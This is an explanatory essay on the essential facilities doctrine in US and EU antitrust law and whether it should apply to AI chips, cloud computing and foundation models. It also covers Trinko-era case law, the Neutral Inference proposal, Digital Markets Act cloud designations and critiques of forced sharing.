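# The essential facilities doctrine applied to AI chips, cloud computing and foundation models

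## When courts in the United States and the European Union make a monopolist share

The essential facilities doctrine is a rule of antitrust law under which a monopolist may have to give its rivals access to an input that they need to compete and cannot reasonably reproduce. Judges developed it in disputes over railroad bridges, power lines and telephone networks. Lawyers and policymakers now debate whether it should apply to AI chips, cloud computing and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products.

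In both the United States and the European Union, a firm is generally free to choose its own customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between firms that restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids a firm to monopolize a market or attempt to do so. Having a monopoly does not by itself violate either section. A plaintiff must also show that the firm won or kept its monopoly through anticompetitive conduct rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognized a private firm's right to choose whom it deals with. Courts therefore treat a refusal to deal (a firm's decision not to supply another firm, usually a rival) as lawful unless the plaintiff shows that an exception applies.

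The essential facilities doctrine is one such exception. The typical defendant is vertically integrated, meaning that it controls an input upstream and competes downstream against firms that need that input. It may have a motive for foreclosure, which means withholding the input to shut out or weaken those rivals. The DOJ and FTC's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* traces the doctrine to lower federal courts, which relied on Supreme Court decisions about railroad terminals in St. Louis and ski lifts in Aspen. Neither decision firmly supports the doctrine, because the St. Louis case concerned a group of firms acting together and the Court expressly left the doctrine aside in the Aspen case.

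### Bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, twenty-four railroads converged on St. Louis, but none ran through it. About half stopped on the Illinois bank of the Mississippi. Railroads could once choose among three routes across the river, each with its own connecting tracks: the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge and the Wiggins Ferry Company's car ferries. Six railroads formed the Terminal Railroad Association in 1889, and it later acquired all three routes. By the time the government sued, fourteen railroads owned the Association.

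In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the railroads that jointly owned the city's terminals had violated both sections of the Sherman Act. Outside railroads were apparently using the terminals and paying the same charges as the owners, but they had no right to do so, and the founding contract let any single owner veto a new member. The river and the hills made another route into the city impractical, and the railroads' own lawyers conceded that the cost of building one was prohibitive for any single company. The Court stressed how unusual St. Louis was. In an ordinary city, it said, a group of railroads could build terminals for their own exclusive use, because other railroads could build too.

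The government wanted the Association broken up, but the U.S. Supreme Court preferred to keep the unified system and open it to other railroads. It gave the parties 90 days to submit a plan that would let any existing or future railroad become a joint owner on equal terms with the fourteen current owners. Railroads that did not want to become owners would be able to use the terminals at a cost as close as possible to what the owners paid. The plan also had to abolish a special charge on traffic from within about a hundred miles of the city. The District Court would settle disputes over terms, and the Association would be broken up if the parties failed to agree on a plan.

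Because fourteen railroads had acted together, the justices did not have to decide when a single firm must help a rival. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished joint action from action by one firm in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a telephone case usually called *Trinko*. He wrote that joint action is a greater threat to competition and is easier to remedy, because a judge can order the group to admit the outsider on the same terms as its members without working out what a free market would have charged.

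*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) came closer to the modern doctrine because it involved a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas and owned the transmission lines. When some towns wanted to run their own distribution systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that this was monopolization. The majority did not use the phrase "essential facility", but lower courts read the case as applying the doctrine. The Court later pointed out in *Trinko* that Otter Tail was already transmitting power for some customers and was denying the same service to others.

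The test that US courts still use comes from *MCI Communications v. AT&T*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, on January 12, 1983. MCI was building a long-distance telephone business and could not reach customers without connecting to AT&T's local networks. The court listed four things that a plaintiff must prove:

- a monopolist controls the essential facility;
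- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it;
- providing access is feasible.

All four are necessary. The last gives the defendant some room to argue about capacity and engineering, but none concerns motive, price or past dealings between the two firms.

### The Aspen lift ticket

*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 19, 1985, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, centered on motive and past dealings. In the early 1960s, three independent companies each ran a ski mountain at Aspen, Colorado. From 1962 they sold a joint six-day ticket that let visitors choose a mountain each morning, and they divided the revenue by counting how many people skied at each one. One of the companies, Ski Co., then bought one of the other two mountains and opened a fourth, leaving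 only Highlands outside its control. Ski Co. and Highlands kept selling the joint ticket in nearly every season, and it outsold Ski Co.'s own multi-mountain ticket after the fourth mountain opened.

Highlands' share of the joint ticket's revenue ranged from 13.2% to 18.5% in the four seasons from 1973 to 1977. For 1977–78, Ski Co. insisted on a fixed share instead of one based on the count, and Highlands reluctantly accepted 15%. For the following season, Ski Co. offered 12.5%. One of its directors later told a Highlands official that he had argued for an offer Highlands "could not accept". Highlands proposed to pay an outside accounting firm to do the counting, but Ski Co. refused to consider it, and the joint ticket ended.

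Highlands then tried to rebuild the ticket on its own. It asked to buy Ski Co.'s daily lift tickets at full retail price, and a Ski Co. official answered, "we will not support our competition". It put together a package with vouchers guaranteed by a local bank, but Ski Co. refused them. When Highlands replaced the vouchers with traveler's checks, Ski Co. eventually accepted those but later set a single-ticket price that, according to Highlands, made the package unprofitable.

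Highlands' share of skiing at Aspen fell from 20.5% in 1976–77 to 15.7% in 1977–78, the last season of the joint ticket, and then to 13.1%, 12.5% and 11% over the next three seasons. Starting from 1976–77 somewhat overstates the decline, because there was almost no snow that season, total visits were less than half the usual number, and Highlands had opened earlier than its rival. In the three seasons before that, its share was between 15.8% and 17.4%. Compared with those seasons, Highlands had still lost about a third of its share by 1980–81.

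A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled, as US antitrust law provides for private plaintiffs. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict without dissent. Stevens accepted that even a monopolist has no general duty to market its product jointly with a competitor. But Ski Co. had ended an arrangement that arose when the market was competitive, that skiers plainly wanted, and that Ski Co. took part in at other resorts. It had also turned away sales at its own retail price and could offer the jury no convincing business reason. The jury could therefore infer that Ski Co. was giving up money in the short run to weaken its rival in the long run.

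The appeals court had relied partly on the essential facilities doctrine, but Stevens wrote in a footnote that the Court did not need to consider it. *Aspen* therefore supports a separate exception, which depends on what the monopolist gave up and why. A plaintiff can use this exception without proving that the input is impossible to duplicate, but it offers little help to a newcomer whom the monopolist has never supplied.

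### What Trinko left standing

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. In late 1999 those competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders in New York unfilled. Federal and state regulators investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and incurred $10 million in liability to its rivals. A New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued under section 2, claiming that Verizon had served rivals badly to keep customers away from them.

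On January 13, 2004, the Supreme Court held that the law firm had no antitrust claim, because a breach of the 1996 Act's sharing duties was not in itself monopolization and Verizon's conduct did not fit any existing exception. Scalia, writing for six justices, placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2 and distinguished Verizon's conduct in three ways. First, Ski Co. had dealt with Highlands voluntarily for years, which suggested that the dealing was profitable and that ending it was a sacrifice. Verizon had dealt with its rivals only because a statute compelled it to, so the Court could not infer its motives from its failures to share. Second, Ski Co. had refused to sell to Highlands even at its own retail price, whereas Verizon was reluctant to sell at a regulated price based on cost. Third, Ski Co. had withheld lift tickets that it sold to anyone else who asked, while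 Verizon did not sell the network elements to the public and had to build new systems to make them available.

The U.S. Supreme Court had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, Scalia wrote, and it saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it here". He added that the doctrine serves no purpose where access already exists, so a plaintiff will struggle when a regulator has effective power to compel sharing and set its terms. The majority also gave policy reasons for caution, chiefly the effect of forced sharing on investment and the difficulty judges have in setting prices. Stevens, who wrote *Aspen*, agreed with the result but did not join the opinion. He and two colleagues would have dismissed the suit because the plaintiff was only a customer of the firm that Verizon had allegedly harmed.

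### American refusal cases since Trinko

The most recent federal appeals court case to test the doctrine concerned the Apple Watch. AliveCor, a medical-technology company, released an app feature in 2017 that used the watch's heart-rate data to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. In September 2018 Apple changed the algorithm behind the watch's exercise mode and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data with developers. AliveCor's feature no longer worked reliably, and the company withdrew it in 2019. Apple had meanwhile launched its own heart-rhythm feature.

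In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled for Apple on January 8, 2026. Judge Michelle Friedland (2026) treated the dispute as a refusal to deal, over AliveCor's objection that it was about a harmful change to a product. AliveCor did not argue that *Aspen* applied. That left the essential facilities doctrine, which the Ninth Circuit recognizes in a four-part form nearly identical to the *MCI* list. Apple did not contest that it had monopoly power over heart-rhythm apps on its watch. AliveCor still lost, because Apple's own feature did not use the data AliveCor wanted, and Apple shared the data its feature did use with developers. AliveCor replied that the shared data allowed only a worse product. Friedland answered that the doctrine entitles a rival to what it needs to compete, not to whatever would let it build a better product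 than the monopolist's.

Under this demanding standard, a monopolist that gives rivals the same input it uses itself is probably safe in the Ninth Circuit, even if it has a better one. But the ruling also preserved the doctrine. *Antitrust Antidote* (Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, 2026) observed that other courts accept only one exception to the right to refuse, which is when a monopolist ends a profitable course of dealing, and called the Ninth Circuit's second exception "troubling". A plaintiff's chances may therefore depend on where it sues.

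Claims resembling *Aspen* have done better. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), a set of lecture slides by Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, lists three appeals court rulings that favor plaintiffs. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (February 24, 2020), the Seventh Circuit rejected Comcast's position that *Trinko* had ended duty-to-deal claims. Viamedia, which sold advertising time for cable companies, had lost access to clearinghouses that Comcast controlled. The judges found many parallels with *Aspen*, including that Comcast had suddenly reversed a voluntary relationship at a cost to itself. They also held that a court cannot accept a defendant's business justification before hearing evidence. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), the Tenth Circuit refused to apply the strict refusal-to-deal test to conduct other than a refusal to deal with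 rivals. That ruling helps plaintiffs who can describe the harm as something other than such a refusal, although Friedland warned in *AliveCor* that courts will look past the label.

The last of Kanter's three cases again concerns power lines. NTE, which generates power but has no transmission network, had an agreement to connect a planned plant to Duke Energy's lines in the Carolinas. Duke canceled the agreement after NTE suspended its payments, and offered a discount to keep a large city customer that NTE was trying to win. On August 5, 2024, the Fourth Circuit sent the case to trial and held that judges must consider a monopolist's conduct as a whole. In its brief to the Supreme Court, NTE argued that Duke did not challenge the finding that a reasonable jury could see an unlawful refusal to deal (NTE Carolinas II, 2025).

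The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal on January 12, 2026, and Duke settled on March 6, just before trial, so no jury decided the case. *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey, 2026), written by defense lawyers, reads the denial as tacit approval of a theory that lawful acts can be unlawful in combination. That reading goes too far, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. But the article is right that canceling a contract after the other side stops paying would probably not be an unlawful refusal to deal on its own.

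### The European conditions

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. A dominant firm, roughly equivalent to a monopolist in American law, has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has explicitly set conditions for compulsory access, which the US Supreme Court has never done.

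The leading judgment is *Bronner*, of November 26, 1998. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian daily newspaper and wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to carry it in the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The Court held that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if three conditions were met together:

- the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks for access;
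- the refusal has no objective justification, meaning a legitimate reason such as security or lack of capacity;
- access is indispensable to that firm's business, because no actual or potential substitute exists.

Bronner's claim failed because newspapers could also reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks. The Court added that a small publisher cannot prove indispensability by showing that it could not afford its own delivery network. It would have to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's. This condition is very hard for a start-up to meet because it assumes an efficient rival of similar size to the monopolist.

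EU law sets a further condition for making a monopolist license intellectual property. In *Magill* (April 6, 1995), broadcasters had used copyright in their program listings to block a weekly television guide covering all channels, which nobody then offered in Ireland. *IMS Health* (April 29, 2004) made this a general requirement that the refusal to license prevent the emergence of a new product for which there is potential consumer demand. In *Microsoft* (September 17, 2007), the EU's lower court loosened the requirement by accepting that a refusal that limits technical development can be enough.

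The Court of Justice has since narrowed the cases in which a claimant must meet the *Bronner* conditions. *Slovak Telekom* (March 25, 2021) concerned a telephone company that offered rivals access to its local network on unfair terms. The Court held that indispensability matters when a firm refuses access outright, because an order to share would override the firm's freedom of contract. A firm that grants access on unfair terms can commit an abuse even if access is not indispensable. Telecommunications rules already obliged Slovak Telekom to open its network, so it could decide only the terms of access. In *Trinko*, the same kind of regulatory duty had counted against the plaintiff.

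The Court of Justice went further in *Android Auto* (February 25, 2025), ruling that indispensability is not required when a dominant firm has developed a platform with a view to letting third parties use it, and not solely for its own business. The case concerned Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make the system work with an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. Google declined, and the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million. Under the ruling, refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse if the platform makes the excluded app more attractive to consumers, even though the app can survive without it. The authority must still show that the refusal is capable of harming competition.

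Google argued that it had no software template for charging apps. The Court accepted that a refusal is justified where access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. The lack of a template alone does not justify a refusal, so the dominant firm must develop one within a reasonable time and may ask for an appropriate payment. AliveCor's complaint that it could offer only a worse product without Apple's data failed in California, but an argument of that kind now has a legal basis in Europe.

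The Court preserved a role for the older *Bronner* conditions in its later judgment in *Lukoil I*, a Bulgarian dispute over access to fuel infrastructure. A European claimant must therefore first establish whether the owner keeps the facility for its own business or has opened it to others.

| Test | When it applies | How much the rival must need the input | What else the claimant must show | What can defeat the claim |
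|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCI* (US, 1983) | A monopolist controls a facility and denies it to a competitor | Competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Denial of access | Access is not feasible, or already exists |
| *Aspen* (US, 1985) | A monopolist ends a voluntary, presumably profitable course of dealing | No separate requirement | Short-term sacrifice aimed at weakening a rival | A valid business reason |
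| *Bronner* (EU, 1998) | A dominant firm refuses access to a facility it keeps for its own business | Indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute | Likely elimination of all competition from the firm asking; for intellectual property, also a blocked new product | Objective justification |
| *Android Auto* (EU, 2025) | A dominant firm refuses access to a platform developed with third-party use in view | Makes the rival's product more attractive | Refusal capable of harming competition | Security, platform integrity or technical impossibility |

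## The case for a duty to share AI chips, cloud capacity and models

Supporters of compulsory access think the AI industry has the same structure that brought railroads and telephone companies before the courts. A few firms control inputs that others cannot duplicate, and those firms compete with their own customers. Nvidia dominates the sale of AI chips and owns stakes in some of the developers that need them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also sell AI products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the use of their models to software companies whose products compete with theirs. Such a supplier can weaken a rival without refusing to supply it, since late deliveries, slower service or a missing feature may be enough.

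Some supporters want judges to apply the existing doctrine. Others expect little from American courts after *Trinko* and want legislators to write a similar duty into statute.

### The argument for going to court

In *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (2021), the legal scholar Nikolas Guggenberger argued that American courts gave up on the doctrine too readily. He thought it suits digital platforms because network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people use it) make a dominant platform very hard to reproduce. He also thought critics had exaggerated how much the doctrine harms investment and how difficult it is to supervise access. Network effects matter less for a chip or a model than for a social network, so a plaintiff in an AI case would need another explanation of why rivals cannot build their own, such as cost or scarce manufacturing capacity.

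Shishene Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, applied the doctrine to Nvidia in a 2026 article for *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication. Demand for Nvidia's best chips far exceeds supply, so the company must decide whom to serve first. A developer that gets more chips sooner can train a better model and win more customers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, which gives it a reason to favor them. Jing is also concerned that nonprofit and open-source developers such as the Allen Institute for AI could lose out if Nvidia put its own investments first.

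Jing argues that if Nvidia cut off the developers it has not invested in, those developers might have claims under both the essential facilities doctrine and *Aspen*. Jing's article places the refusal-to-deal cases under Section 2 of the Clayton Act, which deals with price discrimination, but they belong under Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

Jing concedes that no public evidence suggests Nvidia has favored anyone, and that *Trinko* is an obstacle to both claims. A plaintiff would have to show that Nvidia sacrificed profitable business only to harm competitors. Nvidia might also keep selling to everyone but charge some developers more. To stop that, a court would have to regulate prices, which the *Trinko* majority wanted to avoid.

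So the argument concerns what Nvidia could do, and Jing overstates even that by claiming that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would make favoritism "not just incentivized but required". American corporate law gives directors wide discretion over how to serve shareholders, and Nvidia also makes money on chips it sells to outsiders. Another difficulty is that Nvidia competes with AI developers mainly through companies it only partly owns, whereas the monopolist in *MCI* and in *Aspen* had turned away a direct competitor.

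In Jing's other example, the supplier and the customer are direct competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion deal for compute from SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's training schedule and research priorities from how Anthropic uses the machines. Once Anthropic depended on the supply, SpaceX could also degrade the service or raise the price. Jing also warns that SpaceX might compete less hard against a customer whose success earns it money, a risk that a duty to share would not address.

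### Rules borrowed from public utilities

A utility regulator sets the terms of service in advance for every customer, without requiring a rival to prove an unlawful refusal. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) provides the economic argument for treating AI developers this way. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it grows. Early entrants also have an advantage, and talent, data and compute are scarce. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

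On competition policy, they worried most that a firm with such a monopoly would extend it into the applications that other companies build on its models. They therefore wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and watch for vertical integration. They added that regulators may need to treat developers of the most advanced models much like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, quality standards, disclosure and equal access for customers.

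The comparison covers only the most capable models, because Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among the rest. They also saw one advantage in concentration, since a developer facing less competition may release products more slowly and spend more on safety research. OpenAI was the clear leader when they wrote. Three developers now share most of the business market, which looks more like the "small number" of producers they allowed for than like a single utility.

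Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, based specific proposals on the same tradition in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They examined each layer of the industry, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications, and drew on rules that American law has long applied to railroads, telephone networks and power companies. These rules include non-discrimination duties, which require a supplier to serve similarly placed customers on the same terms, and structural separation, which bars a firm that controls one layer from owning businesses in the next. They also favored public options, such as government-provided computing capacity. Separation goes much further than compulsory sharing, because it removes the supplier's conflict of interest and leaves less for a regulator to police.

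Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) presents the narrower idea of a non-discrimination duty on its own, taken from a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a center that Sitaraman directs. The argument starts from the premise that as models become harder to tell apart, selling access to them may not repay the cost of building them, so developers move into applications. The coding tool Cursor ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and the share prices of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell software and information to those professions, fell sharply.

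Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a coding, legal or financial application as well as a rival model. Google's and OpenAI's terms are narrower and forbid only the development of competing models. Brookings lists three occasions on which Anthropic cut off access:

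- In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a start-up with a coding application, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".
- In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude in testing GPT-5 before its release.
- In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own model development.

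These episodes show that a developer will use its power to refuse access. They are weaker evidence of a threat to independent software companies, because OpenAI and xAI build rival models and OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

Under the proposed rule, a developer could still sell its own applications but could not discriminate unreasonably between similarly situated customers. Brookings doubts that refusing access would work at present, because an application company that loses access to one model can switch to another of similar quality or to a cheap Chinese open model. It fears that all the leading American developers will enforce exclusionary terms as they compete for the same business customers. Brookings also accepts that current US antitrust law offers little help and that Congress is unlikely to pass a new statute soon.

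### Neutral Inference

A ban on "unreasonable discrimination" is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see the discrimination. Besanson and Celani (2026) try to make it measurable in their essay *The Inference Bottleneck*. They expect few outright refusals or predatory prices. They think a model developer is more likely to make small, lasting changes to the quality of the service it sells through its programming interface (API), which it can blame on limited capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

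They call an inference service "cognitive infrastructure", meaning a bottleneck, when it meets all three of these conditions:

- Other companies' products rely on the service, and switching would require substantial re-engineering and testing or would make the products measurably worse, costlier or less compliant with regulations.
- The firm or small group of firms that controls the service also sells products that compete with those of its API customers.
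- The controlling firm can hurt those customers without changing its prices, for example through slower responses, more errors, missing features or delayed access to new model versions.

For firms that control such a bottleneck, Besanson and Celani propose a regime called Neutral Inference. A regulator would apply it only on evidence that many products depend on the service, that the service has kept a lead over close substitutes, and that the provider has expanded into major products that compete with its customers'. The provider would then have three obligations:

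- Equal quality: it may not give its own products materially better service than similarly situated customers receive, after allowing for objective differences in cost and risk.
- Open routing: when a model chooses among outside tools or services, the provider must keep records that auditors can check. The records must list the eligible options, the one selected and any commercial relationship that affected the choice.
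- Fair terms: similarly situated buyers must get non-discriminatory terms, and a fast procedure must be available for disputes.

An auditor would test for equal quality by sending the service repeated requests and comparing the provider's own products with those of outside customers, using the same region, service tier and type of request. The main measures are the share of requests denied and the delay at the 95th and 99th percentiles, which capture the slowest responses. The essay suggests flagging a gap of more than 15% over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider has documented an objective reason for it. For example, if the provider's own assistant gets 95% of its answers within 2 seconds and a rival on the same terms gets 95% within 2.4 seconds, the rival's delay is 20% longer, and a gap of that size lasting all week would trigger a review.

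A gap can have an innocent cause, such as an assistant running in the same building as the model. Controlling for location and network layout should remove some of these cases. Besanson and Celani offer the 15% figure only as an example, not derived from data. They report no measurements of actual providers, so the essay explains how to detect discrimination without showing that it occurs.

Under *Bronner*, a rival with any real substitute loses its case. The essay rejects this strict indispensability requirement because a vertically integrated firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if they have alternatives and stay in business. The firm may even prefer them "living but not thriving", because a wide range of applications makes its platform more attractive while weak rivals take few sales from its own products. The essay's test is therefore whether the provider's conduct materially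 raises rivals' costs or weakens their ability to compete. The Court of Justice took a similar step for unfair terms in *Slovak Telekom*.

Besanson and Celani want enforcement to rely on periodic audits, interim measures and penalties tied to inference revenue, rather than on lawsuits that last a decade. They acknowledge that *Trinko* limits what American courts can order, and point out that the EU already has rules of this type.

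### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act

Those rules are in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. It imposes duties on gatekeepers, firms that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission usually designates a firm whose service passes numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of users. It does not have to prove that an input is indispensable, or even that the firm is dominant.

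Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure do not pass those thresholds. The Commission can still designate such a service after a market investigation, and it opened one for each company on November 18, 2025. On June 25, 2026, it told both companies that, in its preliminary view, their clouds should fall under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains that AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for many years. Their capacity and investment seem to have significantly outpaced those of competitors, and their customers appear to find switching expensive.

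AI strengthened the case in two ways. The European Commission found that a provider's AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. It also found that AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. The Commission thus treated AI as a source of power over cloud customers, but it did not treat the models themselves as a gateway.

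Supporters of designation used language close to that of the essential facilities doctrine. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the decision. Max von Thun, the group's European director, called the two clouds "essential infrastructure" whose owners lock in customers and exclude competitors.

Both companies objected. AWS argued that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that further rules could deter investment in Europe, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growing importance of Google Cloud and Google's Gemini models, TechSpot reported. Microsoft's point has some merit, because if AI tools now decide which cloud provider customers choose, Google's strength in AI is relevant to how secure the two leaders' market positions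 are.

Designation would give Amazon and Microsoft six months to comply. They could not favor their own products, and they would have to make their clouds work with rival services and let customers take their data elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. These duties would make it easier to leave AWS or Azure, but they would not give an AI developer a right to scarce computing capacity. The Act requires fair and non-discriminatory access only to app stores, search engines and social networks. In November 2025 the Commission opened a third investigation, into whether the Act's existing obligations work for cloud computing. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said it would consider whether the rules "need to be updated", PYMNTS reported.

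On October 2, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to adopt the designations in November, although the decision was still a draft and its timing could slip. Stan noted that the Commission had not publicly set a date. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the decision by the end of November. A round-up of the month's digital news that the European Commission (2026) posted on November 30 has four items, none about cloud computing. This is only weak evidence, because such a short list leaves out a lot.

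### Why foundation models are not on the list

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission can designate a firm as a gatekeeper only for one of ten listed "core platform services", which include cloud computing, search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. The list does not include foundation models or generative AI; legislators adopted the Act in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act can still reach a model that a gatekeeper builds into a listed service, such as a search engine. But a firm that offers only generative AI cannot be designated, however large it becomes, as Yaşar and her co-authors argue in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023).

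The DMA High-Level Group, made up of European regulators who advise on the Act, concludes in its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Act's coverage of AI services still needs clarifying. For example, a chatbot might count as a virtual assistant, and a model that a company rents through a cloud might count as part of the cloud service.

Yaşar and her co-authors want legislators to add generative AI to the list. The think tank Open Future asked for something similar for foundation models in *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025). Legislators could define the new category using the AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI.

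*Regulating Gatekeeper AI and Data* (Hacker, Cordes and Rochon, 2023) makes earlier proposals, which concern data and rankings instead of access to models. The Act already entitles business users to the data that their activity on a gatekeeper's service generates, and rival search engines to some of a gatekeeper's search data on fair terms. Hacker and colleagues expect gatekeepers to anonymize the search data so heavily that it may have little practical use. They would broaden these access rights so that newcomers can train competitive models, and would require gatekeepers to shuffle their rankings so that new products are not always stuck below popular ones. They would also add clearer transparency rules to the AI Act.

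The Commission cannot add foundation models to the list by itself. It would have to carry out a market investigation and then propose an amendment to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Even if they adopted it, a developer would gain no right to use a gatekeeper's model on fair terms unless they also extended the Act's access provision to models.

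## The case against forced sharing

*Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles*, a 1989 article by the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda, is still the criticism of the doctrine that lawyers quote most often. Areeda called the rule "less a doctrine than an epithet". He thought judges who invoked it were announcing an exception to a firm's right to keep its creations to itself without explaining what the exception was. The U.S. Department of Justice repeated the charge in *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that it withdrew in May 2009. The report concluded that liability for outright refusals to deal with rivals "should not play a meaningful part" in enforcing Section 2.

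### Areeda's limits

Areeda did not rule out compulsory access altogether. He proposed six limits on it:

- Compulsory access should be very exceptional.
- A facility is essential only if the rival cannot compete effectively without it and cannot practically replicate it.
- A court should not order access unless that is likely to improve competition substantially, through lower prices, more output or more innovation.
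- A refusal is never automatically unlawful, and a legitimate business purpose excuses it.
- The owner's intent is seldom informative, because every firm that turns a rival away hopes to limit competition with itself.
- No court should impose a duty to deal that it cannot explain or adequately supervise.

The requirement of a substantial improvement could defeat many AI claims. If a software company won cheap access to a model and charged its own customers the same as before, the company would take a share of the developer's profit and nobody else would benefit.

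Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, agrees with Areeda's criticism but finds his limits unhelpful. He calls the first two "hopelessly vague" and points out that the second mostly restates the doctrine. He also reads the last limit as requiring a regulator to oversee access, which would conflict with *Trinko*, where the presence of a regulator counted against the plaintiff. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, because Areeda wrote about what a court can supervise, and the *Trinko* majority quoted him on that point with approval.

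Nachbar's own objection is more fundamental, because it is that the four *MCI* elements omit the reason for the refusal. A plaintiff who can show that a refusal was anticompetitive, as Highlands did in *Aspen*, can win under ordinary Section 2 law, so the doctrine makes a difference only for plaintiffs who cannot show this. Nachbar would keep compulsory access as a remedy that courts may order after finding a violation on other grounds.

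A 1991 Seventh Circuit ruling that Guggenberger cites responds to the complaint about vagueness. The court held that the last *MCI* element, feasibility, includes every legitimate business justification for denying access. A judge who applies the test this way does examine the monopolist's reasons, but only after the plaintiff has established the other three elements. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, defended the doctrine as having a "long and respected history" in American courts, but that does not answer the complaint.

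### Trinko's three reasons

The *Trinko* majority worried first about investment. A firm may become a monopolist by building something that serves customers unusually well, and compulsory sharing "may lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest". Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but they would have less reason to do so if a court guaranteed them Nvidia's chips at a regulated price. A cloud provider that had to reserve capacity for competitors would earn less from its next data center, and the competitors might lease space there instead of building their own. A model developer spends heavily on training before its first sale, so an order to supply rivals at the cost of running the model would leave nothing to cover the cost of training. The OECD distinguishes public facilities from private ones because mandatory access can reduce private investment and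 innovation.

How much forced sharing harms incentives depends on the price the rival pays. At the Justice Department's hearings, the law professor Steven Salop proposed a price that compensates the monopolist for the profit it loses when customers move to the rival. Suppose a developer earns a profit of $10 a month on each subscriber to its own coding tool, and supplying the model for one user of a rival tool costs it $4 a month. If all the rival's users would otherwise have subscribed to the developer's tool, the monthly price is $14 per user. If only half would have, it is $9. The developer then loses nothing by supplying the rival, so most of the objection about incentives no longer applies. Users gain less, however, because the rival can undercut the developer only if its other costs are lower.

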